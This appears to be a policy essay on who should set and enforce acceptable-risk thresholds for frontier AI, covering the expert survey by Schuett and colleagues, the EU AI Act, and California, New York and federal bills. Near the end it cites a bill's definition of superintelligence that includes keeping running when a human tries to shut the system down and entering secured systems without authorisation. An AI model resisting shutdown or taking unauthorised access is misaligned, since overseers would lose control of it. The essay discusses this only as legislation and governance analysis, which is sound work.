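A developer knows its models better than anyone else and can act quickly. OpenAI introduced stricter controls on Astra within hours of deciding that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities. A regulator would have needed to learn of the result, understand it and consult its lawyers before acting. A government that had written detailed thresholds in 2023 would also have had to predict which abilities would matter three years later, which companies themselves predicted poorly.

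There is also a precedent outside AI in Norway's petroleum regulations, which require the operator of an oil installation to set its own acceptance criteria for major accidents and environmental harm. *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* (Abrahamsen and Aven, 2012) attributes this requirement to the principle of internal control, under which the operator is fully responsible for identifying and controlling hazards. An advantage of this principle is that an operator that sets its own criteria can't blame a government limit when something goes wrong.

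Abrahamsen and Aven, though, think the authorities should set the criteria. They argue from expected utility theory, the standard economic account of how to choose under uncertainty, that criteria written by an industry won't generally serve society as a whole. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $10 million a year and removes a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of an accident that does $50 billion of damage. Society avoids $50 million a year in expected damage, so the safeguard is worth having. But if losing $5 billion would bankrupt the developer, the accident can't cost it more than that, and the safeguard saves it only $5 million a year in expected losses. A developer that considered only its own money would go without the safeguard and choose a criterion that allowed this.

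Developers can fairly reply that money isn't their only concern. Many of their staff worry about catastrophe, and a serious accident could bring harsh regulation for the whole industry. These motives help, but they vary between companies and may weaken when a competitor gets ahead, so public criteria also have to work for the least careful developer.

The Norwegian regulator, Havtil, has itself been looking at alternatives. *A practical approach to the use of risk acceptance criteria*, which it published, describes a report that builds on earlier work by consultants and covers four approaches. These range from a function-based regime, in which rules specify the result and leave the method to the company, to extended regulatory requirements.

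Developers' knowledge of their models is a much better reason to let them apply a criterion than to let them set one. It helps them estimate whether a model adds 3 or 30 in 1,000,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether an added 3 in 1,000,000 is acceptable. Even for the estimate, developers lack some of the information they need, because governments know more about attackers.

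### The case for regulators

Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds and have better incentives than companies, because most of the people who would suffer from an attack are outside the company. They argue that regulators should ideally set the thresholds, but that companies should do so in the meantime.

A regulator can also limit the total risk from all companies and assign each one a share of that limit, which no developer can do. Companies can't easily negotiate this among themselves, and competition law might hinder them if they tried.

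The most serious objection is that regulators may not be able to do the job, and a regulator that depends on the developer to explain every test is not independent in practice. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that checking compliance with a risk threshold takes a lot of effort and expertise, and that a regulator may have to produce its own risk estimates because companies have a reason to produce low ones. The relevant knowledge may also be scattered across government, with one department responsible for disease and another for cyber attacks.

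Regulators also have bad incentives. An official takes the blame for a disaster but gets little credit for a medicine that arrives two years sooner, and so may set the risk threshold too strictly. A government that wants its country to lead in AI may press for a threshold that is too loose, and it may also be a customer of the companies it regulates. These pressures could partly cancel out, but there's no reason to expect them to balance.

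These objections apply less to setting the level than to the other roles. Setting a level requires a judgement about values and some comparison with other dangers, but not engineering expertise in the latest benchmarks. Governments already make such judgements and comparisons for reactors and aircraft. They could also start with something weaker than a binding number. Koessler and colleagues describe one option in which a developer whose risk estimate exceeded the threshold would have to notify the regulator. The regulator might then have the power to veto the decision, or the developer might need its permission to proceed. This would give officials experience with real cases before anyone had to trust the estimates fully.

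### What 166 experts thought

The best evidence on what specialists want comes from Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a joint project of the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford. In September and October 2024, they asked experts to rate their agreement with 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statements covered thresholds based on risk, capabilities and the computing power used in training, as well as "red lines", which a model must not cross whatever its safeguards.

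| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set them now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set them | −1.43 |
| Accredited third parties should verify whether a system exceeds them | 1.28 |
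| State bodies should verify this | 0.89 |
| Companies should assess themselves | 0.79 |
| Third-party auditors, accredited or not, should verify this | 0.46 |

Of the 98 statements, the experts least liked the one in favor of companies setting thresholds alone, which is the current arrangement in most of the world. They objected much less to companies assessing their own models, perhaps because a company can do that alongside an outside check.

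The two statements about outside auditors differ mainly in whether the auditor needs accreditation, yet their averages are 0.82 apart. This suggests participants cared a good deal about who counts as an auditor.

Participants also agreed strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that governments should be able to enforce them (1.46). They agreed much less about what a government would enforce. They averaged 0.00 when asked whether estimates are too unreliable for a rule such as "if a system exceeds the risk threshold, it may not be deployed". They gave more support (0.83) to pausing when a model exceeds a capability threshold and the company can't provide adequate safeguards.

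The survey's support for stakeholder panels is weaker than it looks. Its example of a panel included governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people, so almost everyone could find something in it to like. The example didn't specify who would have the final say. If the panel only advises, a government could still decide, and if it votes, the outcome depends on how many seats each group gets. Most of the other options contained the word "solely", which made them easy to reject. Someone who wanted a regulator to decide after wide consultation could reasonably have disagreed with "solely by governments" and agreed with "panels".

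Under the joint option, governments might set the outer bounds and companies their individual thresholds. This option was the closest to ordinary regulation, and opinion on it was almost exactly neutral on average.

### How far to trust the sample

Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people to take the survey, 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it, and 166 took part. The 44% response rate is respectable for a long questionnaire, but the sample was not random, and people who find thresholds interesting were probably more likely to answer. All questions were optional, and between 126 and 128 people responded to each statement about who should set thresholds. The paper reports that 116 people finished the survey and 55 didn't, which adds up to 171 instead of 166, so at least one of the figures is wrong.

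Among respondents who gave their details, 61% lived in the United States, Britain or France. By sector, 26% came from academia, 24% from the public sector, 22% (about 25 people) from the private sector and 21% from civil society. Private-sector respondents gave an average score of 0.50 to the idea that companies should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, compared with 1.33 for everyone else. Their lower score is unsurprising, but the size of the gap could easily change with a different 25 people.

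Schuett and colleagues also never directly asked participants whether thresholds were a suitable way to govern AI, and they acknowledge that the survey may have implied that thresholds were suitable. Jonas Schuett had also co-written the earlier paper that argues for risk thresholds. The team sought comments from outside researchers to reduce bias and let participants explain their answers, which helps, but a sceptic of thresholds might have written quite different statements.

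The survey is reasonable evidence that AI policy specialists dislike leaving thresholds to companies alone, because the result is so lopsided that a better sample would probably show it too. It gives little support for any particular alternative. Respondents answered before the EU Code, the state laws and the Hugging Face breach, so their opinions may have changed.

### Asking the public

Survey participants favoured input from the public on average, but less than any other kind of input (0.66, compared with 1.43 for academic institutions and 1.12 for AI companies). Some worried that the public, including the people most at risk, often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much.

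The project also ran a public consultation on the OECD's website. Anyone could answer its six open questions, but only 45 did, and those named include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Lennart Heim, a specialist in computing thresholds. This shows how hard it is to reach ordinary people, and the answers should not be treated as the views of the public.

The worry about technical knowledge matters less if the question is about values. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* gives the principle that other people's activities, such as industry, should not significantly increase the natural risk of our daily lives without our personal consent. Most people could discuss this principle without any training. Nobody can ask 8 billion people for consent to a new AI model, so applying the principle to AI depends mostly on what counts as a significant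 increase in risk.

A rule that other people's activities must not "significantly" raise anyone's risk of death can be turned into a number. In a rich country, a child of about 12 has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a given year, which is close to the lowest risk anybody faces. If "significantly" means by more than 1%, other people's activities may add at most one in a million a year. Many regulators use this limit for individual risk, but a member of the public could argue for 0.1% or 5% instead of 1%. Societal risk would need a separate question.

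American nuclear regulators consulted the public when they set their safety goals in the early 1980s, as Koessler and colleagues note. Koessler and colleagues also mention that stricter limits apply to places such as schools, hospitals and prisons around American oil and gas facilities. Such limits reflect a view about fairness as well as the number of deaths, and the public has as good a claim as engineers to decide these questions.

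A panel of perhaps 100 people, chosen at random and paid for their time, would work better than an open website. They would hear from developers, security officials and critics over several weekends. Ireland used a similar assembly before its 2018 referendum on abortion. The panel could choose between concrete options, such as a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 that frontier AI contributes to an event killing 1,000 people, and would be told how much the stricter choice would delay products. A regulator would then have to adopt the panel's choice or explain in public why it hadn't.

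The organisers would need to test the wording, which they could do by showing half the panel the risk as a chance of disaster and the other half the same risk as a chance of death per person. If the second group accepted a thousand times more risk, the organisers would know they had measured the effect of the wording. Even a good panel would represent only one country, while the model would be available in many.

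### Europe, where the Commission can examine and fine

The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but sets no maximum probability of harm. Each signatory to the Code of Practice chooses its own acceptance criteria and must justify them. The developer therefore sets the acceptable level of risk and applies it, while the law mainly covers verification and enforcement.

The European Commission's powers to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models became usable on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require a provider to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million,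 which is enough to matter in a launch decision.

These are strong powers for enforcing a criterion that the company chose. The Commission has a fairly simple case if a developer skips a test that it promised to run, but a harder one if the developer follows a lax criterion. The Commission could object that the company's justification is inadequate, but it would then need some idea of how much risk is too much. If it ever ordered a company to withdraw a model because the risk was too high, it would in effect be setting the acceptable level of risk for that company after the release. Publishing a level beforehand would be fairer to developers and would protect the public sooner.

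### The American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must describe the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk, review the framework every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days.

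SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 uses similar figures. The legislature has therefore set a severity threshold but not how likely such an incident is allowed to be, so a developer that wrote a lenient framework and followed it would comply.

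California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For the company with $20 billion in turnover, that is 0.005% of a year's revenue, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably deter it more than the penalty.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, came closer to setting a level of acceptable risk. It would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Unreasonable" is vague, but courts would have had the final say on what it meant, rather than the company. The governor negotiated amendments, and the version due to take effect on 1 January 2027 follows California in requiring developers to publish a framework and report incidents. It has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

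Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, filling the auditor's role that California left mostly empty. The value of these audits will depend on whether auditors assess the risk itself as well as checking procedure.

California took up verification separately in September 2026. According to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, SB 813 takes effect on 1 January and creates a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency for "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models. The office says these organisations will need suitable expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. It also says the bill includes working groups in which stakeholders would help identify safety standards. These groups could discuss acceptable risk, but they could just as easily discuss only testing methods.

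According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have had a state commission write two sets of standards for auditors, one for minimum legal compliance and a more demanding one for advanced safety. This would have moved part of the job of setting criteria from companies to the state. Under a voluntary scheme, the companies that most need checking can decline it, though customers and insurers might ask why.

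On the same day, 9 September, California enacted a second law, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists as a law on the registration of AI auditors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes the April 2025 version, which set minimum standards for audits carried out under state law and required auditors to enrol with the state. Registration alone identifies the auditors to the state, whereas accreditation, which the experts in the survey preferred, also involves checking that they are competent.

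### What the companies offered in September 2026

On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it.

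Embedded evaluators would help with verification. Someone who works inside the company for months can notice that staff reran a test because they disliked the first result, which a written report might leave out. American nuclear plants have had resident government inspectors for decades for much the same reason. The nuclear regulator rotates its inspectors so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. They also work for the government, whereas an evaluator under contract with the developer has to think about whether the developer will renew the contract.

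The offer also leaves the company to decide how much risk is acceptable. Evaluators can report that a model exceeds the company's limit, or that the company has no limit, but they can't set that limit or stop a release.

OpenAI's call for national rules concerns enforcement. Unlike the White House accord later that month, a law would also bind companies that refuse to volunteer. OpenAI has commercial reasons to want such a law, since it would hold competitors to the same duties and might replace several state laws. Those reasons make the details of the proposal important, though they don't make it a bad one. For example, requiring each company to follow its own framework would change little for a company whose framework is vague.

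### What Congress might change

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the summer of 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as SB 53. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists its main requirements as incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments.

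The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This power would be the closest American equivalent to grounding an aircraft. But "imminent" suggests that the Secretary would have to wait until the danger was close, and a model that slightly raises the chance of an attack for years might never qualify. The Secretary is also a political appointee, who might be reluctant to stop a leading American company.

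Other proposals divide the roles differently. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would have NIST lead a process for testing and verifying models. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to set the limit. Their bill would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to accelerate AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. A legislature has the best democratic claim to set such a limit, but this definition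 shows how hard it is to write one into law. Models already on sale probably meet the definition if one of these abilities is enough, but if all of them are required, a very dangerous model could fall outside it.

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026, but a Republican president will be able to veto their bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without Obernolte, who hasn't yet agreed to the changes. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

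The biggest change concerns state laws. The original bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the state laws. On 19 November Trahan published an outline under which the federal law would set a minimum standard, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that industry and state representatives at a panel in Washington on 1 December disagreed about how much AI regulation to leave to the states. Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association said that definitions and duties that differ between states would burden companies, especially small ones. That concern is weaker for frontier developers, since rules that start at 10²⁶ operations affect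 very few small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, wanted the states to keep issues such as fraud and children's safety but thought the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He still called three years "a lifetime in AI" and opposed a proposal to override state laws for that long.

Fiefia's division makes sense for setting the level, because a pandemic would spread beyond Illinois and fifty different limits would be hard to justify. The argument is weaker for verification, because a second state's auditor may find something the first missed.

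A federal floor would also require someone to decide whether a state law is "more protective", and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who that would be. Suppose a federal law required an audit every two years with full access to training records, while Illinois required one every year with less access. A developer could argue that the Illinois law was weaker, and Illinois could argue that it was stronger. Without a stated level of acceptable risk, a court would have no common measure to compare the two laws.
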